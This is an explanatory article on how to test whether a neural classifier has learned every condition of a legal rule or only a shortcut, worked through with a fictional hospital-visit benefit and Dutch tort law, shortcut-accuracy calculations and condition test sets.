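# Testing Whether a Neural Classifier Has Learned the Conditions of a Rule or a Shortcut

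## What it means to learn a rule rather than a shortcut

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A neural classifier learns to do this from examples instead of following written instructions. When the examples are decisions made under a rule, the classifier may learn that rule or only something close to it, and a high score is not enough to tell which. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) gave an early demonstration that a neural network can decide about 99% of claims for a welfare benefit correctly while ignoring two of the benefit's six conditions.

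### The welfare benefit

The benefit is fictional. It helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital, and a claimant is eligible only if all six conditions hold.

| Condition | Features | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claimant is of pensionable age: 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | Age (0 to 100), sex | Threshold that depends on sex |
| 2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five contribution years | Five true-or-false features | Count: four out of five, in any order |
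| 3. The claimant is the patient's spouse | One true-or-false feature | Boolean (true or false) |
| 4. The claimant is not absent from the UK | One true-or-false feature | Negated Boolean |
| 5. The claimant's capital does not exceed £3,000 | Capital (0 to 10,000) | Threshold |
| 6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, 50 miles or more for an out-patient | Distance (0 to 100), patient type | Threshold that reverses with patient type |

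*Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) presents a generator for such cases and ranks the conditions by how hard they should be for a network to learn. The spouse condition ranks as the easiest, followed by absence, capital, contributions, pensionable age and distance. The last two are harder because the effect of one feature depends on another. Sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 64. Distance is harder still because thirty miles qualifies the spouse of an in-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an out-patient, so distance without the patient type is almost useless for predicting eligibility.

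In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not" and ⇔ "exactly when", the benefit looks like this:

```
Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6

C1 ⇔ (Sex = female ∧ Age ≥ 60) ∨ (Sex = male ∧ Age ≥ 65)
C2 ⇔ at least 4 of Con1, Con2, Con3, Con4, Con5
C3 ⇔ Spouse
C4 ⇔ ¬Absent
C5 ⇔ ¬(Capital ≥ 3000)
C6 ⇔ (Patient = in ∧ Distance < 50) ∨ (Patient = out ∧ Distance ≥ 50)
```

(A claimant with exactly £3,000 qualifies under the wording and fails under the formula. The generator follows the formula.)

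The rule is the whole formula, which determines the correct outcome of every case. C1 to C6 are its conditions, each true or false of a given case. The outcome is the label the rule assigns, here either eligible or not eligible.

### What a test score measures

Each of Bench-Capon's networks takes a case as 64 numbers, one for each node in its input layer. Twelve of these are the features in the table, and the other 52 are "noise" features with no bearing on eligibility, which he added to see whether irrelevant information would do harm. Weighted links carry the values through one or more hidden layers to a single output node, where 1 means eligible and 0 means not eligible. Training runs a case through the network, compares the output with the correct outcome, and, if they differ, adjusts the weights and a constant at each node called its bias. This repeats over 2,400 labelled cases until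 the outputs are close enough to the labels. The smallest network, with twelve nodes in one hidden layer, has 780 weights to adjust.

Training uses only features and outcomes, not the conditions of the rule, and it stops at any setting of the weights that reproduces the outcomes well enough. This made neural networks attractive for law in 1993, because nobody had to analyse the domain first. But a network can reproduce the outcomes without having learned the conditions, so the result needs checking.

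The usual check is to hold some cases back from training and count how many the network gets right. Bench-Capon used 2,000 fresh cases from the same generating program, run with a different random seed. Such a test can detect a network that has memorised its training cases, but not one that depends on a peculiarity of how the program makes cases, because the test cases share it. In his data, ineligible claimants usually failed several conditions at once, so a network could reject nearly all of them without considering age or distance. Claimants who failed on age alone were equally rare in the training and test data.

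Held-out accuracy measures how often a network agrees with the rule on cases like those in its training data. To score well, the network must classify most of the common cases correctly, but its answers on rare cases barely affect the score.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the name "shortcut learning" to a family of failures that researchers had been describing separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The latter is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. The paper's toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does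 no better than random guessing once the shapes can appear elsewhere, because it had learned to sort the pictures by location.

At least three decision rules would have passed the test on similar pictures. One uses shape, one uses location, and one uses the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also do well on held-out data of the same kind. Within that last group, only the intended solution keeps working when the data change in a systematic way, and the other rules are shortcuts.

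They concede that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that for complex problems this solution is mostly impossible to write down. The rule for the welfare benefit is written down, so a shortcut can be defined more strictly as a decision function that agrees with the rule on most cases like the training cases but not on all the cases the rule covers.

This definition covers two different kinds of shortcut. The location of a star is a cue from outside the rule that happens to accompany the right answer. The shortcut in the 1993 networks was the rule itself with two conditions missing, and it used only features that a benefits officer ought to use. A reader who looked only for suspicious features would not have detected it.

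### Why Bench-Capon invented a benefit

Bench-Capon was interested in open texture, the legal term for concepts whose boundaries no definition settles in advance. He asked whether a network can classify such cases successfully, whether examining the network can uncover an acceptable rationale for its classifications, and whether rules describing the problem can be derived from it. "Rationale" has since become the standard word in this literature. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, use it to mean the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied.

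He answered yes to the question about classification. He was much more guarded about the rationale, because the networks with good scores treated the distance condition, and in two of three cases the age condition, as always true. He was mostly sceptical about deriving rules. He trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as input and the features as outputs, so that a feature with no influence should come out near 0.5. Spouse and absence stood out clearly, but two of the noise features ranked above sex. Distance and patient type did not stand out, as expected for features that can take any value as long as the combination is right.

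Bench-Capon studied open texture using an artificial benefit with perfectly sharp conditions because, in a real and poorly understood domain, there is no way to evaluate the rationale a network arrives at. One can tell that a network has missed two conditions only if one already knows that there are six. The artificial domain also let him generate training and test cases with whatever properties he wanted. He admitted that the problem was open-textured only to someone who did not know the conditions, and added that blurring the sharp boundaries gave broadly the same results.

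The task has a fixed doctrine for the network to recover, with no precedents, new circumstances or competing values, so it is weak evidence about legal reasoning in general. It still shows that a network can score 99% without learning two of the rule's conditions. If anything, such a gap would be harder to see in a real domain.

Shortcuts are harder to identify in real judgments, where no formula determines which phrases a model may legitimately use. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal claims from summaries of published decisions. They suspected that phrases written with hindsight, such as "claimant failed to", revealed the outcome. A model restricted to 200 suspect phrases, 4% of the 5,000 available, scored 56 on a 100-point measure, compared with 62 for the model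 that used all 5,000 and about 51 for legal experts working from the same summaries. This is good evidence that a few phrases are enough to achieve most of the full model's score. It is less clear that all 200 are illegitimate. A language model had selected them, and when a law professor checked a sample of 30, the two agreed on only 53%. One of the selected phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is also how lawyers name a kind of wage claim.

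### Three senses of having learned the rule

To find out how a network had learned to treat pensionable age, Bench-Capon fed it cases in which the other five conditions held, varied age and sex, and plotted the output. He described this method as an examination of the network's internals. It reveals a good deal, but it doesn't involve looking at any weights or hidden nodes. "The network has learned the rule" can mean at least three things, and they call for different tests.

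Learning a rule can mean that the network gives the right outcome on every possible case. If there are few cases, one can test them all. Steging and colleagues formalise Dutch tort law so that ten true-or-false features determine whether someone must repair another person's damage, which gives 1,024 possible cases. The welfare benefit has about 52 billion possible cases before its 52 noise features are included, and each of those features multiplies the number by 101. With that many cases, testing a sample can find errors but cannot prove that there are none. The alternative is formal proof. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as the decision problem of whether a given network satisfies a stated rule about its inputs and outputs.

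Learning a rule can also mean responding correctly to each condition, so that when all the other conditions hold, the output changes exactly when that condition changes. Bench-Capon's plots test this, and so does a condition test set, a collection of cases in which every condition but one is guaranteed to hold. A network that agrees with the rule on every case must respond correctly to each condition, but responding correctly to each condition doesn't guarantee complete agreement. A network could be right about every claimant who fails only one condition and still, because of how its weights combine, classify a claimant who fails two as eligible.

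Learning a rule can also mean that the network computes each condition internally, so that some internal quantity represents "is of pensionable age" and the output depends on it. Outputs alone cannot establish this, because a table listing all 1,024 tort cases with their outcomes would agree with the rule completely without computing any condition. Researchers can test for internal computation with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a condition from the network's internal activations, and with interventions, which change an activation to see whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

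The gap between behaviour and internals is not peculiar to lookup tables. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that it exists in the simplest networks with a hidden layer, those that only multiply an input x by two matrices of weights:

```
y = W2 W1 x
```

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W1 x to Q W1 x but leaves the output the same for every x, because the two changes cancel. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to pick a solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, drew an elephant. They also showed that the same internal representation can serve different functions, and that a network must represent the structure of its task to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to have a low error on new data. A purely linear network could not compute the welfare rule,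 which needs thresholds, but they found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished image shows the network's output for every input it can receive. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and builds the image from orderly, reusable parts. The other was trained conventionally, and it splits what should be a single regularity into pieces and tangles them with others. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same defect, but their evidence comes from very small networks. The skulls do show that two networks can agree on every input and still compute their outputs differently. Similarly, two networks that assess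 benefit claims might approve the same claims even if one works out pensionable age once for all claimants and the other works it out separately for in-patients' wives and out-patients' husbands.

### Where reasons matter

The difference between a rule and a shortcut does not matter in every field. Bench-Capon observed that a correct answer is justification enough in image and speech recognition, while in law "the performance must also be justified". One might reply that a claimant who was rightly refused has lost nothing, however the classifier reached its decision.

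One reason to care whether a classifier has learned the rule is that a shortcut may not keep producing the right outcomes. People tend to claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real applicants who fail would probably fail on one or two conditions and by a small margin. A shortcut gets these cases wrong. Bench-Capon made this argument but did not think it conclusive, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

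The other part concerns what courts and public bodies owe the people they decide about. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) hold that appropriate legal reasoning takes precedence over predictive accuracy, because a court's legitimacy comes from its reasoning. They asked GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to decide 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Under two of the prompts the model was right 77% of the time, the same score as answering "violation" in every case, and under the third it got one more case right. Law students rated the reasoning quite differently from prompt to prompt, and the best-rated reasoning came from one of the prompts that scored 77%. With 22 cases the differences in accuracy mean very little, but nobody could have told from the accuracy figures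 which answers were well reasoned.

European law has begun to give people a right to reasons for automated decisions. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract at €10 a month. The court held that the company behind the automated credit score must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 86*). These systems include those that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits (European Commission, *Essential Services*). Under amendments that the European Parliament adopted, the obligations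 on stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

Suppose a man of 58 with £5,000 in capital claims the hospital benefit, and a network that ignores age refuses him. An official who takes the reasons from the regulations will tell him that he is too young and has too much money. Both reasons disqualify him under the rule, but the network refused him only because of his capital. If he had £2,000 instead, the network would grant him the benefit, even though he would still be seven years too young.

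## How much accuracy a shortcut can earn

Anyone who knows a rule's conditions and how its cases are generated can calculate, before training, how accurate a given shortcut would be. For the welfare benefit, a classifier that ignores both age and distance should get about 99.8% of ordinary test cases right.

### Two ways of making ineligible claimants

Half of the claimants in Bench-Capon's data are eligible. His program chooses their feature values at random within the permitted ranges, so that they satisfy all six conditions. It then generates the ineligible half in one of two ways.

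For multi-failure data, which Steging and colleagues call type A, the program divides the ineligible claimants into six equal groups, one for each condition. Everyone in the spouse group, for example, fails the spouse condition. The program draws their other features at random from the full range, so most of them fail at least one other condition. The average ineligible claimant fails 4.1 of the six conditions.

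Single-failure data, or type B, has the same six groups, but in each group the program makes the other five conditions hold. For example, a claimant in the spouse group is old enough, has paid her contributions, is in the UK, has little capital and lives at a suitable distance, so the only reason to refuse her is that she is not the patient's wife.

A set of 2,400 cases has 1,200 eligible claimants and 200 in each ineligible group. Steging and colleagues also generated sets of 50,000 to check whether a shortage of data explained the 1993 results. Neither method of generating cases imitates real claimants. Steging and colleagues concede that equal groups may be unrealistic, but equal sizes mean that each condition accounts for a sixth of the refusals.

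### The formula

Take a classifier that ignores some conditions and applies the others perfectly. It approves every eligible claimant, because a person who satisfies all six conditions satisfies any selection of them. It also refuses every ineligible claimant who fails a condition it applies. Its only mistakes are ineligible claimants who pass all the conditions still in use, so:

```
shortcut accuracy = 1 − P(negative) × P(all conditions still used hold | negative)
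```

Here a negative is an ineligible case, and the bar means "given".

Bench-Capon did this calculation with counts to explain how his networks could score so well without using age and distance. He assumed that each condition fails half the time by chance. Of the 1,200 ineligible claimants, 800 belong to the groups for the four conditions still in use, and the classifier rejects them all. Of the other 400, half fail the first of those four conditions, half of the rest fail the second, and so on, which leaves 25 that the classifier wrongly accepts. That is 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, or an accuracy of 98.95%.

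One half is right for the true-or-false conditions but too generous for contributions and capital. With the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues later published, a random claimant has paid at least four of five contributions with probability 6/32, or 0.1875, and has less than £3,000 with probability 0.3. The four remaining conditions all hold by chance with probability 0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0141. Only the age and distance groups, two of the six, can produce mistakes:

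```
multi-failure data:    1 − 1/2 × 2/6 × 0.0141 = 0.9977
single-failure data:   1 − 1/2 × 2/6 × 1      = 0.8333
```

The 99.77% and 83.3% figures, and those below that rest on the same published ranges, are new calculations that do not appear in the papers. For comparison, Bench-Capon's networks scored between 98.75% and 99.25% on multi-failure test cases, and those that Steging and colleagues trained on 50,000 cases averaged 99.8%. Neither set of network scores is high enough to rule out the shortcut.

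The formula works for any selection of conditions.

| Conditions ignored | Accuracy on multi-failure data | Accuracy on single-failure data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 99.96% | 91.7% |
| Spouse | 99.96% | 91.7% |
| Spouse and absence | 99.82% | 83.3% |
| Age and distance | 99.77% | 83.3% |
| Age, distance and absence | 99.30% | 75.0% |
| All except contributions and capital | 98.13% | 66.7% |

A classifier that checks only contributions, capital and marriage would score 99.3% on multi-failure data. That is higher than the average of about 98.9% for the networks that Steging and colleagues trained on 2,400 cases. A score near 99% therefore doesn't show how many conditions a network has missed, or which ones.

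Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise, one can count cases. In Dutch tort law, a person must repair damage only if the act can be imputed to them, through their own fault, the law or common opinion. Of the 1,024 possible cases, 912 are negative, and in 16 of these imputability is the only condition missing. If half of the test cases are negative and all negative cases are equally likely, a classifier that ignores only imputability will score 1 − 1/2 × 16/912, or 99.1%. Counting also works for real records if someone has recorded whether each condition holds in each case.

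### The evidence against the shortcut

Training penalizes a shortcut only on the cases it gets wrong. The age-and-distance shortcut would wrongly approve about 6 claimants in 2,400 multi-failure cases and about 117 in 50,000, which is still under a quarter of one percent. In 2,400 single-failure cases, it would wrongly approve 400.

Wrong labels could easily obscure the six cases that contradict the shortcut. Steging and colleagues note that actual decisions on welfare benefits often have a high error rate. If clerks had recorded just 1% of the outcomes wrongly, the training set would contain 24 wrong labels, four times the number of contradicting cases.

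The data contained few claimants who failed on age or distance alone, but the same calculation, done for each condition separately, shows that this cannot fully explain why the networks missed those conditions.

| Condition | Probability that it holds by chance | Ineligible claimants who fail it | Fail it alone, in 2,400 cases | Fail it alone, in 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.38 | 68% | 1.4 | 29 |
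| Contributions | 0.19 | 84% | 2.9 | 60 |
| Spouse | 0.50 | 58% | 1.1 | 22 |
| Absence | 0.50 | 58% | 1.1 | 22 |
| Capital | 0.30 | 75% | 1.8 | 37 |
| Distance | 0.50 | 58% | 1.1 | 22 |

The rows for spouse and distance are identical. A network loses the same accuracy by ignoring either one, and it sees the same number of claimants who fail on that condition alone. Yet Bench-Capon counted the spouse condition among the four that his networks had discovered, while all three networks treated the distance condition as always satisfied. (They cannot have applied the other four perfectly, because they scored only 72% to 77% on single-failure cases, below the 83.3% that the pure shortcut would earn.)

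The spouse condition depends on a single input, whether the claimant is the patient's spouse. Every claimant who is not the spouse is ineligible, so a classifier that used only this input would be right 79% of the time. The distance condition as a whole is just as informative, but it combines two inputs, and a classifier that used only one of them would do no better than chance.

Bench-Capon's reversed network shows the same contrast. For an eligible claimant, it output 0.995 for spouse, but 0.56 for distance and 0.409 for patient type. An output of 0.5 gives no information.

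Age fits this explanation less well. It is a strong predictor even without sex, and the reversed network gave it 0.779. Yet two of the three networks approved claimants of any age when the other five conditions held. They may have treated age as one piece of evidence among several, which could lower the output but never by enough to refuse a claimant who met the other conditions. This would barely reduce accuracy on multi-failure data, because a claimant who is too young nearly always fails another condition too. The 1993 experiments do not establish whether this happened.

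### Why training favours the shortcut

Many settings of the weights make the training error small. Research since 2020 has tried to explain why training tends to reach some of these settings and not others.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied the tendency of training to find simple functions. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In one experiment, a simple feature that needed only one piece predicted the class correctly 95% of the time. The data also had complex features, in which the two classes alternated in seven bands, and each of these predicted the class correctly 100% of the time. The networks scored about 95%. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, which showed that the networks had not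 used the complex features. When the simple feature was removed, networks of the same size learned the complex features perfectly from the same number of examples.

This resembles the welfare data. When the average ineligible claimant fails four of the six conditions, almost any few of them are enough to identify that claimant. The conditions therefore become near substitutes as predictors, even though a claimant must meet all six to be eligible. Shah and colleagues' networks lost five points of accuracy by relying on the simple feature, while a network loses less than a quarter of a point on multi-failure data by relying on the simple conditions.

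Researchers disagree about how completely networks ignore complex features. Shah and colleagues also joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, and found that networks classified the pairs by the digits alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzed the most important components of networks trained on the same task, and found that the networks generally do attend to the vehicles. A network may thus pick up a feature that has little or no effect on its answers. The preference for simple features also appears in more natural images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classify textures from a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predict better.

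In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. They built datasets from two hidden features and varied both properties, for instance by making one feature's signal up to 64 times as strong. They compared each network's reliance on the more available feature with that of the statistically best classifier. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks preferred the more available feature even though it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it. In multi-failure data, the spouse and distance conditions are equally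 predictive but differ greatly in availability.

A third line of work concerns what the training procedure leaves undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. In medical imaging, language processing and other applications, they found that models differing only in such arbitrary choices had similar test scores but behaved differently under tests of specific abilities. The 1993 networks are a small example. Only the network with three hidden layers took any account of age, and it had the lowest test score of the three.

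### When the evidence is enough

These accounts explain a preference for shortcuts, but not when a network will give one up. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the function itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong:

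```
total cost = bits to describe the function + N × (average correction bits per case)
```

N is the number of training cases. The function's description has a fixed length, while the corrections get longer as N grows. A simple shortcut therefore gives the shorter total description on small datasets, and a more complex rule does so once there are enough cases for its shorter corrections to outweigh its longer description. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and colour was an easy but unreliable clue. They predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch from one kind of feature to another, and the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

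One can apply the second half of this sum to the welfare benefit. Suppose the age-and-distance shortcut gives each claimant it approves the correct odds of being eligible. Correcting its predictions on 2,400 multi-failure cases then takes about 52 bits, so a network saves at most that many by learning both missing conditions. The saving is about 1,080 bits on 50,000 multi-failure cases and about 1,300 bits on 2,400 single-failure cases. By this measure, the small single-failure set contains more evidence for the two conditions than a multi-failure set twenty times its size. This agrees with the finding that networks retrained on single-failure data follow both conditions much more closely. The sum cannot predict exactly when a network will learn the conditions, because we don't know how many bits it needs to learn them. Also, Marty and colleagues considered features that compete to predict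 the label, not conditions that must hold together.

How hard a condition is to learn depends partly on its form. The distance condition is an "exclusive or". It holds when either the patient is an out-patient or the hospital is less than 50 miles away, but not both. The general version is parity, which depends on whether the number of true inputs in a group is odd or even. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity because it is provably hard to learn and because an experimenter can easily set how reliable and how complex each parity feature is. Earlier theoretical work that Paren reviews found that parity is hard mainly because it does not break down into simpler correlations that a network could learn first. In one experiment, Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one parity feature that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, networks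 fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings they struggled to use the parity feature when it was spread over ten or more bits. They had much less trouble with shorter parities, so a network can readily learn an exclusive-or of two inputs. Steging and colleagues' networks also learned the distance condition almost perfectly in a reduced version of the benefit that had only the age and distance conditions and no noise features, where ignoring distance would have lowered accuracy to about 90%.

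Even a small minority of contrary cases can sometimes be enough for a network to learn the true rule instead of a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. In 90% of the training cases, the largest number alone gave the right answer. Networks with two layers and two attention heads learned the true rule in 77% of runs. When the largest number gave the right answer only half the time, no better than chance, the same networks never learned the rule.

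Chou and Hoang propose that a network soon gets the easy cases right, after which those cases barely affect the weights and the contrary ones dominate training. They measured this shift but have not yet shown that it causes the improvement. One-layer networks almost always kept using the shortcut. Their data also had one contrary case in ten, compared with about one in 430 in the welfare data.

The training algorithm also affects how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent, which tends to learn features one after another from strongest to weakest, with Muon, a newer method that learns them at the same time. The experiment used handwritten digits with one extra pixel that revealed the answer. Gradient descent relied on the digit for longer when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when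 the pixel was bright, so changing the algorithm does not reliably prevent shortcuts.

If the inputs contain errors, a shortcut may even be the most accurate predictor available. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on true-or-false inputs, some of them flipped at random, and then tested the transformers on clean inputs. For many randomly chosen functions, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy data without learning the true function. Peters and colleagues explain that the best predictor for noisy inputs is often simpler than the function that produced the labels. In such cases, even the best possible accuracy on held-out data with the same kind of noise would not be evidence that the network had learned the rule.

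### The missing-evidence objection

Faulting a network for missing a condition can seem unfair when only a few of its training cases depended on that condition. D'Amour and colleagues observe that training data often lack the information needed to tell the intended solution from a spurious one. Marty and colleagues go further and say that choosing a compact but wrong explanation on little data is "not a failure of the learner", because the data do not justify anything more complex. On this view, the 1993 networks drew a reasonable conclusion from their training cases, and whoever generated those cases is at fault.

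The objection is largely right about the cause, but not completely, because the same data contained equally few claimants who failed only the spouse condition, and Bench-Capon's networks learned that condition. The shortage of evidence meant that a shortcut lost little accuracy, and the form of the conditions helped determine which shortcut the networks took.

The objection is about whether the data or the training is to blame for the gap, but a benefits office that wants to use the network needs to know whether it will approve a 40-year-old whose claim is otherwise in order. The answer is the same in either case, and an ordinary test score doesn't reveal it. D'Amour and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should test explicitly for any behaviour that held-out accuracy does not guarantee.

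If a network learns a shortcut because only six of 2,400 cases contradict it, a larger network is unlikely to help. It makes more sense to look for claimants who fail on age or distance alone. But Bench-Capon pointed out that someone who does not know the conditions cannot tell whether past decisions resemble multi-failure or single-failure data, and so cannot tell which claimants are missing.

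## Building a test set for a single condition

Someone who knows the conditions can invent the missing claimants. Bench-Capon used 42 invented claimants, men and women aged 0 to 100 in steps of five, to plot the age condition. Steging and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. A tester first measures a classifier's ordinary accuracy. If it is high enough to make the classifier worth examining, the tester builds a test set for each condition of interest and runs the classifier on it. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet specify how to build these sets, but their examples follow a common procedure.

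### The procedure

1. Write the rule as a combination of conditions and list the features that each condition uses.
2. Choose one condition as the target.
3. Give the features of the other conditions values that make those conditions hold.
4. Vary the target's features over their full range, in every combination.
5. Label each case by applying the whole rule.
6. Record the share of positive cases.

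Step 3 makes the outcome depend only on the target. The other features can still vary between cases. A claimant can meet the capital condition with £40 or £2,900, and it is better to include both, because a network may treat age differently depending on how much money the claimant has.

Labelling by the whole rule in step 5 checks step 3. If a label differs from the truth of the target condition, one of the other conditions has failed by mistake. A classifier that answers "yes" to every case would score the share of positives, so readers need that share to interpret the result.

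### The age and distance sets

For their age set, Steging and colleagues used both sexes and 20 ages, from 5 to 100 in steps of five, and generated 1,000 claimants for each of the 40 combinations. Women qualify at nine of these ages and men at eight, so 17 of the 40 combinations, or 42.5%, are positive. The 1,000 women aged 60 all meet the other five conditions, but some have paid all five contributions and others only four, and their capital, distance from the hospital and 52 noise features also vary.

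The distance set has the same structure, with 20 distances and two patient types. Each distance suits exactly one patient type, so half of the cases are positive whichever distances the tester picks.

When there are few other features, a tester can list every way of meeting the other conditions instead of sampling them. For example, the reduced benefit has only the age and distance conditions. At each whole mile from 0 to 100, one patient type meets the distance condition, which gives 101 combinations of distance and patient type. Combining these with 21 ages and two sexes gives 4,242 cases, the published size of the age set for that version.

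### A rule from the Dutch civil code

The benefit's six conditions are independent and must all hold. Real statutes often contain alternatives and exceptions, and the same fact may matter to more than one condition. Dutch tort law has all three complications. Steging and colleagues based their formula on Verheij's analysis of its two central articles, 6:162 and 6:163, in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases* (2017).

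Under these articles, a person must repair damage if five conditions hold.

- Someone has suffered damage.
- The person's act caused it.
- The act was unlawful. It violated a right, a statutory duty or the unwritten law of proper social conduct. A ground of justification, such as a police officer's command, excuses the violation of a right or a statutory duty.
- The act can be imputed to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion.
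- If the act violated a statutory duty, that duty was meant to prevent this kind of damage. A dentist who loses business to an unlicensed competitor cannot recover the loss on the ground that the competitor had no licence, because licensing protects patients and not other dentists.

With a descriptive name for each of the ten true-or-false features, the formula is:

```
Duty to repair ⇔ Damage ∧ Caused ∧ Unlawful ∧ Imputable ∧ Purpose

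Unlawful  ⇔ Unwritten ∨ (Statute ∧ ¬Justified) ∨ (Right ∧ ¬Justified)
Imputable ⇔ Fault ∨ Law ∨ Opinion
Purpose   ⇔ ¬(Statute ∧ ¬Protects)
```

(Steging and colleagues print the labels of two conditions the wrong way round, calling fault, law and common opinion "unlawfulness" and the three kinds of violation "imputability". The statute is clear about which is which, and the sizes of their test sets agree with the statute.)

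Before writing the formula and building a test set, the tester has to decide which reading of the law is correct. The text of article 6:162 allows justification for all three kinds of unlawful act. Verheij follows a common Dutch doctrine that excludes violations of unwritten law, which holds that an act with a good justification would not violate proper social conduct. Of the 1,024 possible cases, 112 are positive under this doctrine and 70 would be positive under the literal reading.

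### Counting the tort cases

In the unlawfulness set, Damage and Caused are always true. Imputable holds in seven of the eight combinations of Fault, Law and Opinion, and the set includes all seven. The other five features have 32 combinations. The set excludes eight of these because the act violates a statutory duty that was not meant to prevent the damage, so the purpose condition fails. Pairing each of the remaining 24 with each of the seven gives 168 cases.

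The act is unlawful in 16 of the 24 combinations, so 66.7% are positives. Twelve combinations have no ground of justification, and the act is unlawful in the ten of those that involve some violation. The other twelve have a justification, and the act is still unlawful in the six that violate unwritten law.

The imputability set pairs each of those 16 combinations with all eight combinations of values for the three grounds of imputability, which gives 16 × 8 = 128 cases. A case is negative only when none of the three grounds is present, so 87.5% of the cases are positive.

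Both sets contain the same 112 positive cases and differ only in their negatives. Any condition test set that lists every possibility has these same positives, because a case that meets the target condition and all the other conditions is a positive case under the rule. Steging and colleagues built the sets for unlawfulness and imputability, and the other three rows below are new calculations from the same formula.

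| Target condition | Cases in the set | Share positive | Cases that fail only this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 224 | 50% | 112 |
| Causation | 224 | 50% | 112 |
| Unlawfulness | 168 | 66.7% | 56 |
| Purpose of the statutory duty | 154 | 72.7% | 42 |
| Imputability | 128 | 87.5% | 16 |

Only 16 cases test whether a network finds no liability when an act cannot be imputed to the person. Steging and colleagues say that the slight imbalance in the age set does not matter because the data is used only for testing. That is reasonable when 42.5% of cases are positive, but when 87.5% are, a network that treats every act as imputable will get a score that looks respectable. The tester should therefore count errors on positive and negative cases separately.

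### What software testers do

Steging and colleagues compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program on cases whose correct answers they know. Programmers can usually run that component by itself, but a trained network has no part for pensionable age that can be run separately, so the tester has to isolate the condition by choosing suitable inputs.

A closer parallel is the testing that the aviation standard DO-178B requires for the most safety-critical aircraft software. As Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, the tests must show that each condition in every decision in the code independently affects that decision's outcome. The basic way to show this is to change one condition, keep the others fixed and observe that the outcome changes.

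Testing every combination of n true-or-false inputs takes 2ⁿ tests. For a decision with 36 inputs, that would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. As a compromise, the requirement is only to show the independent effect of each input, which generally takes a minimum of n + 1 tests, or 37 for this decision.

Hayhurst and colleagues work out which tests each logical operator needs, and their results also apply to legal rules. An "and" needs one test in which every input is true and, for each input, one test in which only that input is false. For the welfare benefit, that means one eligible claimant and, for each of the six conditions, one claimant who fails only that condition, as in single-failure data.

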